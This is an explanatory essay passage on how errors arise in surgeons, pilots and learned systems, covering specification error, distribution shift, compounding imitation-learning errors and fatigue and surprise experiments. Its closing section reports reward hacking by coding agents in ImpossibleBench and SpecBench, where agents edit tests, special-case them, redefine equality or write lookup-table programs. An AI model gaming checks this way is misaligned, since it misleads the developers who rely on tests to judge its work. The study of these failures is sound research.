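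Suppose designers train a robot to clip and cut the cystic duct and specify the loss as the number of minutes it takes. What they really care about is minutes plus injuries, and they would count one bile duct injury as equal to 1,000 minutes. The best policy takes 20 minutes and injures the duct in one operation in 1,000, so its true loss is 20 + 1 = 21. The robot learns to finish in 12 minutes but injures the duct in one operation in 50, so its true loss is 12 + 20 = 32. It is worse than the best policy by 11, which the equation divides as follows:

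| Bracket | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L(p) − S(p) | Harm from the robot's policy that the specified loss leaves out | 32 − 12 = 20 |
| S(p) − S(p*) | How much worse the robot's policy is than the best one on the specified loss | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| S(p*) − L(p*) | How much the specified loss overstates the true loss of the best policy | 20 − 21 = −1 |

The middle value is negative because the robot is faster than the best policy. Someone who looked only at the specified loss would conclude that the robot was excellent.

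Better training is aimed only at the middle bracket. Suppose the designers train the robot for longer, and it learns to finish in 10 minutes but injures the duct in three operations in 100. The middle bracket falls from −8 to −10, as the designers intended. The harm that the specified loss leaves out rises from 20 to 30, so the true loss goes up from 32 to 40. Training can't change S(p*) − L(p*) at all, since the robot's policy does not appear in it. To reduce the other two brackets reliably, the designers have to change the specification, in this case by adding injuries to the loss. (Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by means its designers didn't intend.)

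S(p*) − L(p*) is positive when designers penalise something harmless. For example, if they counted every extra grasp as an error, they would penalise the sensible adaptations to difficult anatomy that some of the Veracruz surgeons may have made.

A system that copies people also has a specified loss. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) distinguish between the task loss, which measures how badly the system does the task, and the "surrogate" loss that training minimises, which measures how far the system departs from the demonstrator. Designers often use the surrogate because they can't observe the task loss. If the surrogate is distance, a two-millimetre error adds the same loss in empty space as next to the main bile duct.

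Whatever the demonstrator did also counts as correct under the surrogate. Even a perfect version of SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, would therefore reproduce the technique of the research assistants who demonstrated the task.

### Training error

If the designers specify the loss perfectly, L and S are the same, and the first and last brackets are zero. The system will still usually fall short of the best policy because its model, data and training are limited. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), divide this shortfall into three parts.

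Approximation error arises when the best possible rule is not in the family of rules that the designers chose for the computer to search. For example, a model that sees only the current image and has no memory can't follow the rule "cut only after placing three clips" if tissue has covered one of the clips.

The estimation error arises because the computer has only a limited number of examples. It looks for the rule with the lowest training loss (the average loss on those examples), which may not be the best rule in general. If the duct happened to run to the left in every training organ, a policy could fit the data perfectly by always reaching left.

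The optimisation error arises because the computer may stop before it finds the rule with the lowest training loss. In symbols, let p_F be the best rule in the family and p_n the rule in the family with the lowest training loss. Then:

S(p) − S(p*) = [S(p_F) − S(p*)] + [S(p_n) − S(p_F)] + [S(p) − S(p_n)]

The brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, in that order. Bottou and Bousquet take the average of each over the possible sets of training examples. They also describe how designers can trade one part for another:

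| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of rules | Falls | Rises | – | Rises |
| More examples | – | Falls | – | Rises |
| Less exact optimisation | – | – | Rises | Falls |

(A dash means no typical direction.)

The best choice depends on whether examples or computing time is scarcer. If designers have few examples but plenty of computing time, they can make the optimisation error negligible but still have to balance the other two kinds of error. If they have more examples than they can process, it may be better to optimise roughly and use the time saved to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet analysed large problems with simple models and found that the methods worst at minimising the training loss gave the best results on new cases.

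Surgical robots are probably among the systems with too few training examples, even though SRT-H had over 18,000 demonstrations. The usual theory assumes that examples are independent, but these demonstrations came from only 34 gallbladders. Hundreds of recordings of the same organ can teach a system a lot about gripping but very little about how anatomy varies, for which the number of independent examples is closer to 34.

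More data also brings diminishing returns. In the results that Bottou and Bousquet cite, the shortfall shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Halving it therefore takes two to four times as many examples, which for SRT-H could mean preparing another hundred pig organs.

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error is less reliable for modern neural networks, which are often large enough to fit all their training examples. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), classical theory suggests that some of these networks should be unable to learn, yet very large networks need not do badly on new cases. The shortfall can still be divided into three parts, because the division is only a way of accounting for it, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this division.

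Even a system with no training error would make some errors. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls the error of the best possible predictor the Bayes error. For example, if the tube visible in a view of inflamed tissue is the cystic duct in 70% of patients and the main bile duct in the other 30%, and nothing in the image tells them apart, the best guess is "cystic duct". That guess will be wrong in 30% of these patients however much data the system has had. An X-ray of the bile ducts could reduce this error by adding information.

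A surgeon who sees only the same image is subject to the same Bayes error. If she can also order an X-ray, she has more information, and comparing her errors with the robot's will partly measure the value of the X-ray.

### Distribution shift

So far, the training examples have come from the same conditions as the cases the system handles in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Researchers usually distinguish three types by what changes and what stays the same.

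In a covariate shift, the system receives a different mix of inputs than it did in training, but the correct response to each input stays the same. If a hospital trains a robot on healthy day-case patients and then uses it for emergencies, the robot will encounter inflamed tissue more often, but the right way to handle a given piece of tissue will not have changed.

In a label shift, the conditions the system must recognise become more or less common, but each condition looks the same as before. Suppose a camera system checks for gangrene, or dying tissue, by looking for a dark patch on the gallbladder. The patch appears in 80% of gangrenous gallbladders and 10% of others. In the hospital where the system was trained, 50 of every 1,000 gallbladders are gangrenous, so 40 gangrenous ones and 95 others have the patch. The chance that a patch means gangrene is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. In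 a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 are gangrenous, the chance is 160 out of 240, or about 67%. A system that learned in the first hospital to treat a patch as probably harmless would be wrong about most patches in the second.

In a concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. Suppose a hospital starts to require an X-ray of the bile ducts in every gallbladder removal. After clipping the gallbladder side of the duct, the surgeon used to place another clip, but now cuts a small opening to inject dye for the X-ray. The image at that point is the same as before, so a robot that learned from old recordings will still place the second clip.

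A covariate shift can change an error rate a great deal without any change to the system. Suppose a robot errs in 1% of operations in common conditions and 30% in rare ones, such as a crossed artery. If rare conditions make up 1% of operations, its overall error rate is:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%

If the robot moves to a hospital where they make up 20%, the rate is:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%

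The robot is equally capable in both hospitals, but its error rate is more than five times as high in the second. Rare conditions account for under a quarter of its errors in the first hospital and nearly nine-tenths in the second.

A small test is unlikely to reveal this weakness. If 1% of organs are unusual, a test on eight organs, like the one for SRT-H, has about a 92% chance of including no unusual ones. Collecting more training data from the first hospital would be an inefficient way to fix the problem, because 99 of every 100 new examples would show common conditions. The designers would do better to find and record cases with crossed arteries.

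### How one error leads to another

A learned system can also cause a distribution shift by its own actions. When a robot places its gripper slightly too far left, the next camera image differs from anything the demonstrators recorded, since they placed it correctly. The robot is then more likely to err again, and another error takes it even further from the recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how badly this can affect a system that copies experts.

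Suppose the system errs with probability ε at each step when it is in situations the expert would have reached. The task has T steps, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the system's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the system more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps to go wrong after it. Ross and colleagues note that in some tasks the extra penalty does grow this fast.

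If a system has a 0.001 chance of error at each step of a 100-step task and recovers from every error before the next step, it will get 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps wrong on average. If its first error instead causes it to get every later step wrong, the chance that it is wrong at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Over 100 steps, this adds up to about 4.9 wrong steps, or 49 times as many. (The theorem's upper limit is 10.) In a 200-step task, the expected number of wrong steps doubles to 0.2 with recovery and almost quadruples to 18.8 without it.

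The average of 4.9 can mislead because few individual tasks are close to it. The system completes about 90% of tasks without error and gets about half the steps wrong in the rest. An observer who watched five tasks would probably see no errors.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross and colleagues showed that if one error adds a cost of at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u equal to 3, that limit is 0.3 in the 100-step task. This result requires ε to be the error rate in the situations that the system itself gets into, not just in those the expert reaches. So the system itself needs to have learned how to recover from errors that an expert could recover from.

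Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The designers train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. They let that policy perform the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The designers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them and repeat.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros. It is harder to use in surgery, because a partly trained policy has to operate on something and a surgeon has to judge thousands of images. The SRT-H demonstrations that deliberately start from a faulty position serve a similar purpose, but the research assistants had to guess which faults the robot would produce.

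In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that simple copying can do better than the T² result suggests. For systems that use the same rule at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what the expert did, they put an upper limit on the chance of departing from the expert at any point in the task, however long the task is. If that chance stays fixed, doubling the length of the task can at most double the expected number of wrong steps. When they trained systems to copy a simulated walking robot and an expert at an Atari game, the shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

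Those results depend on assumptions that may not hold in an operating theatre. They assume that the family of rules includes the expert's own rule, which excludes approximation error. The more favourable result also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. When the expert's actions vary, as two research assistants' surely do, Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth can return unless errors are easy to recover from.

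Continuous movements can make the problem worse. A program playing a video game chooses from a few buttons and can match the expert exactly, but a robot arm will almost always be off by a fraction of a millimetre. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some such tasks the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, however long the demonstrations are. A deviation that grew by 5% at every step, for example, would be about 130 times its original size after 100 steps.

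This result concerns the worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also moved continuously, and they saw no such growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the system choose a short sequence of movements at once, and collecting demonstrations from a wider range of situations. Researchers will have to measure how fast errors grow in gallbladder surgery.

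### Which sources have a human counterpart

Unfamiliar conditions cause errors in people too. A surgeon who trained on easy cases may make a rule-based mistake by applying a familiar rule to inflamed tissue, where it no longer fits. But she may also notice that the anatomy looks strange and stop to think or call a colleague. A policy like SRT-H's turns any image into a movement unless the designers add a check for unfamiliar images.

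Specification error resembles a misunderstood aim. If managers praise surgeons for short operations, some will hurry, but a surgeon knows without being told that saving eight minutes does not justify cutting the main bile duct. The robot in the earlier example had no way to learn this, because its loss function measured only operating time.

Estimation error is similar to human inexperience, and more practice on varied cases reduces both. Compounding errors also have a partial counterpart in people. The surgeon who cut the main bile duct and then clipped the second tube made her second error because of the first, and the airline crew that kept reprogramming its computer got further from the right path. People in these situations can still realise that they are lost, although confirmation bias makes it harder.

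Flipped bits and optimisation error have no obvious human counterpart. Neither does an identical fault in thousands of copies of a system, though a bad procedure that everyone follows, like the one that misled operators at Three Mile Island, is probably the closest human case. Even then, people read a procedure differently, and one of them may question it.

Some sources of human error have no counterpart in machines. A worn robot joint gets worse with use, as a tired surgeon does, but rest does not restore it. A robot also isn't startled by an alarm or distracted by a nurse's question.

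A robot can still make an error that looks identical to a human slip on video. In the previous section's example, a surgeon meant to take an X-ray but, after an interruption, placed her usual clips from habit. A robot might place the same clips because almost all of its training examples ended that way. A reminder from a colleague could have prevented the surgeon's error, because she knew what to do and had only lost track of it. The robot had never learned what to do, and a reminder would help only if its designers had trained it to respond to one.

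## Experiments on tired and stressed people

In *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, Bereuter, Fries and colleagues (2026) tested surgeons in Dresden in the middle of a night shift. They broadly found that tired surgeons took longer over an exercise than rested ones but got about as much of it wrong. This would be expected if tired people slow down before they make more errors.

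### The Dresden trial

The researchers recruited 20 surgeons and 55 medical students. The students had never done keyhole surgery, so the researchers first trained them to a set standard. Everyone then did three exercises with keyhole instruments in a training box: moving small objects between pegs, cutting out a circle, and stitching and tying a knot. They did all three once rested and once short of sleep, at least 24 hours apart, with the order of the two sessions chosen at random. This randomised crossover trial let the researchers compare each person with themselves, and the random order kept practice from favouring one condition.

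The rested test took place in the morning and the night test usually between 1 and 2 a.m. The surgeons took the night test during a real shift that had begun at 10 a.m., and they had typically been awake for 17 hours when they took it. The students simulated a night shift. They got up by 8 a.m., walked at least 6,000 steps during the day and evening, sat two online surgery exams and went without coffee. They had typically been awake for 19 hours by then.

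The surgeons' median results were:

| Exercise | Time, rested | Time, short of sleep | Speed of dominant hand, rested | Speed, short of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between pegs | 142 s | 192 s | 7.4 cm/s | 3.1 cm/s |
| Cutting a circle | 144 s | 168 s | 7.1 cm/s | 3.0 cm/s |
| Stitching and knotting | 265 s | 241 s | 5.2 cm/s | 2.8 cm/s |

When tired, the surgeons took 35% longer over the pegs and 17% longer over the circle. The difference in knotting time could easily have been due to chance. The students hardly slowed down, and they cut the circle faster when tired (173 seconds against 196). An observer who did not know who was tired counted the errors, and the number did not differ significantly in either group on any exercise.

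Bereuter and colleagues suggest that tired people may change how they move, perhaps without noticing, in order to stay accurate. Their suggestion fits the theory, but the trial did not test it. A test would have required stopping the surgeons from slowing down, for example with a time limit, and seeing whether errors rose.

Some of the movement data look odd. In the peg exercise, the space through which the surgeons' dominant hand moved shrank from 81 to 10 cubic centimetres when they were tired, and the middle half of the tired surgeons ranged from 5 to 70. Tiredness may have caused this, or the tracking device may have recorded some of the sessions differently.

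### How much the Dresden trial could detect

Bereuter and colleagues did no power calculation to work out beforehand how many people they would need to detect an effect of a given size. This matters most for the errors. Suppose each surgeon has a 10% chance of making a certain error when rested and a 20% chance when tired. Among 20 surgeons, we would expect between three and four to make it only when tired and one or two only when rested. For the usual exact test for paired results to reach significance, at least six would have to make it only when tired, even if none made it only when rested. A trial of this size would therefore usually miss a doubling of the error rate.

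The researchers also made 48 comparisons of force, time and movement without correcting for multiple comparisons. If tiredness had no effect at all, about two of these would look significant by chance. The students' faster cutting could be one of them, since it only just reached significance, but the surgeons' slower peg transfer is much less likely to be a chance result.

The trial also can't separate the effect of time awake from that of time of day, because the students always took the tired test at night and the rested one in the morning. A surgeon who had slept all afternoon might also be slow at 2 a.m. Researchers would have to test people at the same hour after different amounts of sleep to tell the two effects apart. The distinction may not matter to a hospital that wants to know whether surgeons are slower at night, since the two usually occur together, but it matters to one deciding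 whether a nap would help. The students also had to avoid coffee before the night test but could drink what they liked before the morning one.

The surgeons took the night test with about seven hours of their shift left and before the body clock's low point, so they might have done worse at five in the morning.

Among the sleep-deprived students, the 32 who felt very tired pressed harder than the other 23 in two of the exercises. The very tired surgeons also had a higher peak force in one exercise. How tired people felt was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between night and morning. The exercises also tested only execution, not decisions such as which duct to cut.

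Small experiments on tired surgeons are common, and researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from them than the data support. In *Impact of Timing During Simulated Vitreoretinal Surgery by Trainees*, Markan, Tigari and colleagues (2025) had eight trainee eye surgeons operate on a simulator in the morning and again in the evening, after eight or nine hours on duty. They counted 10 complications in the morning and 15 in the evening. The difference was not significant, and they concluded that the time of day does not alter performance. But the 50% increase is, if anything, weak evidence that it does. An experiment with eight people is too small to show whether operating in the evening is harmless or considerably more dangerous.

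Bereuter and colleagues cite a review by Reijmerink and others in which about half of 24 simulator studies found that surgeons performed worse when they lacked sleep. Small studies of a modest effect would produce mixed results like these.

### Trials of doctors' schedules

Researchers can also test tired doctors at their real work by randomising the rotas of whole hospital units. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for junior doctors in intensive care, one with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts limited to 16 hours. The doctors made 36% more serious medical errors on the schedule with long shifts, according to *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020).

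The Brigham and Women's Hospital news release *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* describes the 2004 result as 36% fewer errors on the shorter shifts. The reduction is actually about 26%, because the error rate on the longer shifts was 1.36 times the rate on the shorter ones, and 1 ÷ 1.36 is 0.74. The release also notes that the trial took place at a single hospital and kept the doctors' workload constant. To do this, the researchers had four junior doctors in each unit during the months with shorter shifts, instead of the usual three.

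The 2020 paper reports a larger trial called ROSTERS, in six children's intensive care units across the United States. Each unit used one schedule for a year and the other for the next, in random order, and the researchers collected data in the last eight months of each year. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Physicians followed the junior doctors around the clock, for 72,102 hours, and nurses searched the patients' charts. Two other physicians, who did not know which schedule was in use, then classified each suspected incident.

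With shorter shifts, the doctors slept nearly four hours more per week and did better on tests of alertness. Yet they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on that schedule, compared with 79.0 on the one with long shifts. (A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.) In the researchers' statistical model, the error rate was 53% higher with shorter shifts (relative risk 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72).

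### Why the relative risk is not the ratio of the raw rates

Dividing 97.1 by 79.0 gives 1.23, not 1.53. The raw rates pool the errors from all six units, regardless of when they happened. The model allows for differences in the units' usual error rates, and for errors being more common, or easier to find, in one half of the trial than in the other.

Suppose a trial has only two units, and each has 1,000 patient-days on each schedule:

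| Unit | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 errors (long shifts) | 45 errors (short shifts) |
| B | 90 errors (short shifts) | 90 errors (long shifts) |

The totals are 135 errors on short shifts and 110 on long ones, a ratio of 1.23. But errors did not fall in unit B when it switched to long shifts, as they should have if only the schedule mattered. The numbers fit exactly if errors are 1.5 times as high on short shifts and also 1.5 times as high in the second period, perhaps because the observers got better at spotting them. Unit A gets both increases, so its errors go from 20 to 20 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 45. In unit B, the two effects cancel out. The model's estimate of the relative risk would therefore be 1.5, not 1.23.

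The real trial had six units, and differences in their numbers of patient-days can also make the two figures differ. Neither figure describes a typical unit, because results varied widely between units. Serious errors fell by about three-quarters at one unit (relative risk 0.24), hardly changed at two, and rose at the other three (relative risks 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90).

### Workload in ROSTERS

Workload might explain both the increase and the variation. The doctors worked fewer hours on the new schedule, and unlike in 2004, the units did not bring in enough extra doctors to make up for it. The average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8. Errors increased at the three units with the most patients per doctor to begin with and fell at the unit with the fewest. Handovers between shifts are a less likely explanation, since they became more frequent at all six units, including the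 one that improved.

When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The relative risk fell to 0.54, which would mean that shorter shifts nearly halved errors for a given workload. Charles Czeisler, the senior author, emphasises this result in the hospital's news release.

The result is fragile. When the researchers grouped workloads into quarters instead of using the exact numbers, the relative risk was 0.74, and when they grouped them into thirds, it was 1.32, an increase again. One reason may be that they had only one workload figure for each unit on each schedule, or twelve in all, from which to separate the effects of workload, schedule, period and unit. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

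The higher workload was also partly a result of the new schedule. The 1.53 figure therefore estimates what happens when hospitals shorten shifts in the way these six did. The adjusted figures try to estimate what would happen if hospitals also hired enough doctors. The 2004 trial tested this at one hospital, but ROSTERS did not. Both trials are consistent with the view that fatigue and overload each increase errors. HEART also gives shortage of time a much larger multiplier than disturbed sleep, although having more patients is not quite the same as being short of time.

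The FIRST trial (2016), by Karl Bilimoria and colleagues, compared surgical training programmes with stricter and looser limits on shifts. Rates of death and serious surgical complications did not differ between the two groups, and in 2017 the American body that accredits training programmes again allowed first-year doctors to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours. But FIRST measured harm to patients rather than errors. Most first-year surgical trainees also spend only a minority of their time in the operating theatre, as Landrigan and colleagues point out, so their tiredness may have had little chance to affect an operation.

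### Experiments that induce stress

Researchers can't ethically frighten a surgeon during an operation, so they mostly use simulators. *The effects of stress on surgical performance* (Tam, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 19 studies, 15 of them in simulated settings. Some experimenters staged a crisis, such as sudden bleeding or a severe allergic reaction. Others made people do a second task at the same time, hurried them, or changed the music or the room temperature.

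Moorthy and colleagues (2003) had 13 surgeons do keyhole surgery exercises in quiet conditions, with a second mental task, with background noise, under time pressure, and with all three stressors together. The surgeons made more errors under each stressor than in quiet conditions, and performed worst with all three combined.

Zheng and colleagues (2022) gave 30 medical students a peg exercise. For some of them, a simulated patient deteriorated and went into cardiac arrest during the exercise, while an observer distracted them and told them to work faster. These students moved faster and more jerkily than the others and handled the tissue less carefully. The tired surgeons in Dresden slowed down, so stress and fatigue may affect movement differently. However, the students' speed is not surprising, because the observer had told them to hurry.

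Methods of inducing stress can impair performance even when they don't make people feel stressed. A second task takes attention away from the first whether or not it upsets anyone, and people who hurry usually become less accurate even if they are calm. When Poolton and colleagues (2011) tested 30 students, the students found time pressure the most stressful, but a second task slowed them down most and made their instruments travel furthest. How stressed people feel is therefore a poor guide to how badly they will perform.

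Tam and colleagues write that all the simulator studies found a decline in technical skills, but they name three that did not. In one, music did not affect simulator scores, and in another, a warmer room did not affect performance. The reviewers repeat the explanation that these conditions were probably not stressful enough. That may be true, but as with the inverted-U curve, researchers could explain away any negative result this way unless they measure stress independently. In another study in the review, Schuetz and colleagues (2008) had 18 surgeons remove simulated gallbladders. Those who showed a stress reaction moved less efficiently but had fewer failures, such as torn vessels and missing clips.

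Communication and teamwork also seemed to suffer, but few of the simulator studies measured them. Louridas and colleagues (2015) staged an allergic reaction and found no difference in these skills between trainees who had mentally rehearsed the operation and those who had not.

Tam and colleagues rated six of the 19 studies at low risk of bias, twelve at moderate risk and one at high risk. Only four were crossover trials, and the simulator studies had between 10 and 53 participants each. Several studies measured stress during the exercise instead of comparing stressed people with calm ones. They found that more stressed people did worse, but doing badly could also have caused the stress. There is fairly good evidence that distraction and time pressure impair performance on simple surgical exercises, but much weaker evidence that feeling stressed does so by itself.

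### Pilots short of sleep

*Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review, covers seven studies of pilots who stayed awake for 17 to 62 hours. Their performance measurably declined after about 18 to 21 hours. Working memory declined before flying performance did, as we would expect if well-practised flying places less demand on working memory. *Fatigue in Aviation*, an earlier review, reports several studies in which flight performance fell significantly after 24 hours awake. If surgeons are like pilots in this respect, the Dresden researchers tested their surgeons just before the decline usually starts.

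The order in which abilities decline may depend on the tests used. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes an experiment in which people flew a simulator and took three tests every three hours during 35 hours without sleep. One test had them do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Their accuracy in tracking a target began to fall before their scores for alertness and working memory did.

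Repeated testing can also hide the effect of sleep loss, because people improve with practice. *Sleep, time, and space* describes nine volunteers who stayed awake for 28 hours and practised a simulated robotic task designed for astronauts. A higher share of their capture attempts succeeded in the last session than in the second. They were probably still learning, and without a rested group that practised equally, nobody can tell how much better they would have done with sleep.

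These experiments mostly measure how precisely or quickly people perform, so they don't yield an error rate for a tired pilot.

### Pilots taken by surprise

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 airline pilots the same emergency twice to measure the effect of surprise. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down first, even though the aircraft is losing height.

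All the pilots practised recovering from stalls in the simulator. In one test, they knew that a stall was coming. In the other, the researchers told them that the stall exercises were over and that they would now rate some illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to look away from the flight displays and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots took the test with the unexpected stall first.

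The researchers checked four parts of the standard recovery procedure. Out of 20 pilots, this many did each part correctly:

| Part of the procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough, and for long enough, to avoid repeated stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

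If each missed part counts as an error, the pilots made 34 errors in 80 opportunities (43%) when they expected the stall and 60 in 80 (75%) when they did not. No pilot did better when surprised. All of them recovered safely in both tests, so a count of crashes alone would have shown no effect. They lost an average of about 1,700 feet when surprised and 1,500 feet when not.

The pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it. Some of this difference may come from distraction rather than surprise, because the pilots were looking at the sickness scale when the unexpected stall began. Fear is a less likely explanation, since they did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise test. Casner and colleagues found much the same when they tested 18 pilots with a stall, a sudden change of wind and an engine failure on take-off.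 According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise*, these pilots responded more slowly and less correctly when the emergency was unexpected.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise. They had 26 pilots each fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulator, including a lightning strike, an engine failure and a screen that went black. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click once for each odd number and twice for each even one. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

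Pilots' responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, or about a fifth of a second slower across the whole scale. Startle had no significant effect on accuracy, and surprise had no significant effect on speed or accuracy. An engine failure, which pilots had to correct by hand, slowed responses by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise, so being busy seems to have mattered more than being startled.

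This result is compatible with the earlier experiment. Landman and colleagues gave pilots the same event with and without surprise and measured how they flew. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention pilots had left for a second task, which they had told the pilots to neglect if necessary. Their analysis also removed the average differences between scenarios, which removed much of the variation in surprise. They did not randomise how startled each pilot felt, so the link with startle is a correlation within an experiment.

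### Stakes and teams

Researchers choose who is tired or surprised, and when, so they can show that the condition causes a change in performance. Landman and colleagues changed only how they presented the stall, so they could attribute the missed steps to that change. The result holds for the people, task and conditions they chose, and these differ from ordinary work in at least two important ways.

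One limitation of simulator experiments is that the pilots are not in real danger. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a 2026 review, reports that real flights cause more anxiety and larger changes in heart rhythm than matching simulator scenarios. Pilots who know they are safe may stay calmer than in a real emergency, but they may also take less care than they would with passengers on board. It is therefore hard to tell whether error rates are higher or lower in simulators than in real flights.

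Most of the experiments also test people alone, while surgeons and airline pilots work in teams that catch some of their errors. Suppose a surgeon errs in 2% of steps when rested and 4% when tired, and an assistant catches nine errors in ten. Tiredness then raises the rate of uncaught errors from 0.2% to 0.4%, doubling it just as it would for a surgeon working alone. But the assistant is probably tired too. If he catches only eight errors in ten, the uncaught rate is 0.8%, four times the rested rate. If he knows that the surgeon is tired, checks harder and catches 19 in 20, the uncaught rate is 0.2%, the same as when the surgeon is rested.

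## Experiments on learned systems

Researchers have more control over learned systems than over surgeons and pilots. They can give a system the same task 30 times without it retaining any memory of earlier attempts, or train two copies that differ in only one respect. This lets them vary the goal, the training or the working conditions one at a time and see how each change affects the errors.

### A high score without finishing the race

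OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a player raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

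This is a specification error with hardly any training error, since the program was very good at collecting points. The program did not complete the race, but anyone who compared only the scores would have ranked it above people.

One game can't show how often such errors happen. Most of the recent measurements come from large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, working as coding agents that write, run and correct programs. Software suits these experiments because developers usually check programs with automated tests, which stand in for what the developer wants, as points stood in for racing in the game.

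### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes must have departed from the instructions. The researchers told the AI agents to put the instructions first and not to edit the tests.

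The researchers made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. They ran the known correct solutions on the larger software tasks and removed any task those solutions still passed.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 76% of the larger tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

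GPT-5 exploited contradictory tests in 92% of puzzles under looser instructions, but in 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the stricter instructions, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still exploited them in 33% of puzzles. On the larger tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents a way to report a faulty task and stop. On the larger tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the problem therefore came from a set-up that offered no acceptable way to finish, which Reason would probably have called a latent condition.

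These rates apply only to tasks with no honest solution. If 1 in 100 real tasks had a contradictory test, an agent that exploited 54% of those tests would do so in about 0.5% of all tasks. It might also exploit tests that it could have passed honestly, which this experiment can't measure.

### When an honest solution exists

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that agents could complete properly, from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping records one at a time, and a hidden test would combine both in a single query.

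The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps grew with task size. The largest was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the fitted trend.

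Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which seems too strong. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But an agent could also try to build a working database and fail to get its parts to work together. That would be a training error. Weaker models would make such errors more often, and they did have larger gaps.

In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, more capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. The two findings are compatible because skill narrows the gap in *SpecBench* by helping an agent build a program that works, while in *ImpossibleBench* no working program can pass, so skill can only help the agent get around the tests.

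More rounds of revision by the agents did not reliably close the gap either. The severe cases persisted and often got worse. One would expect this if the extra work goes toward reducing the specified loss, and the harm comes from things that loss doesn't measure.

### How far the rates depend on the test

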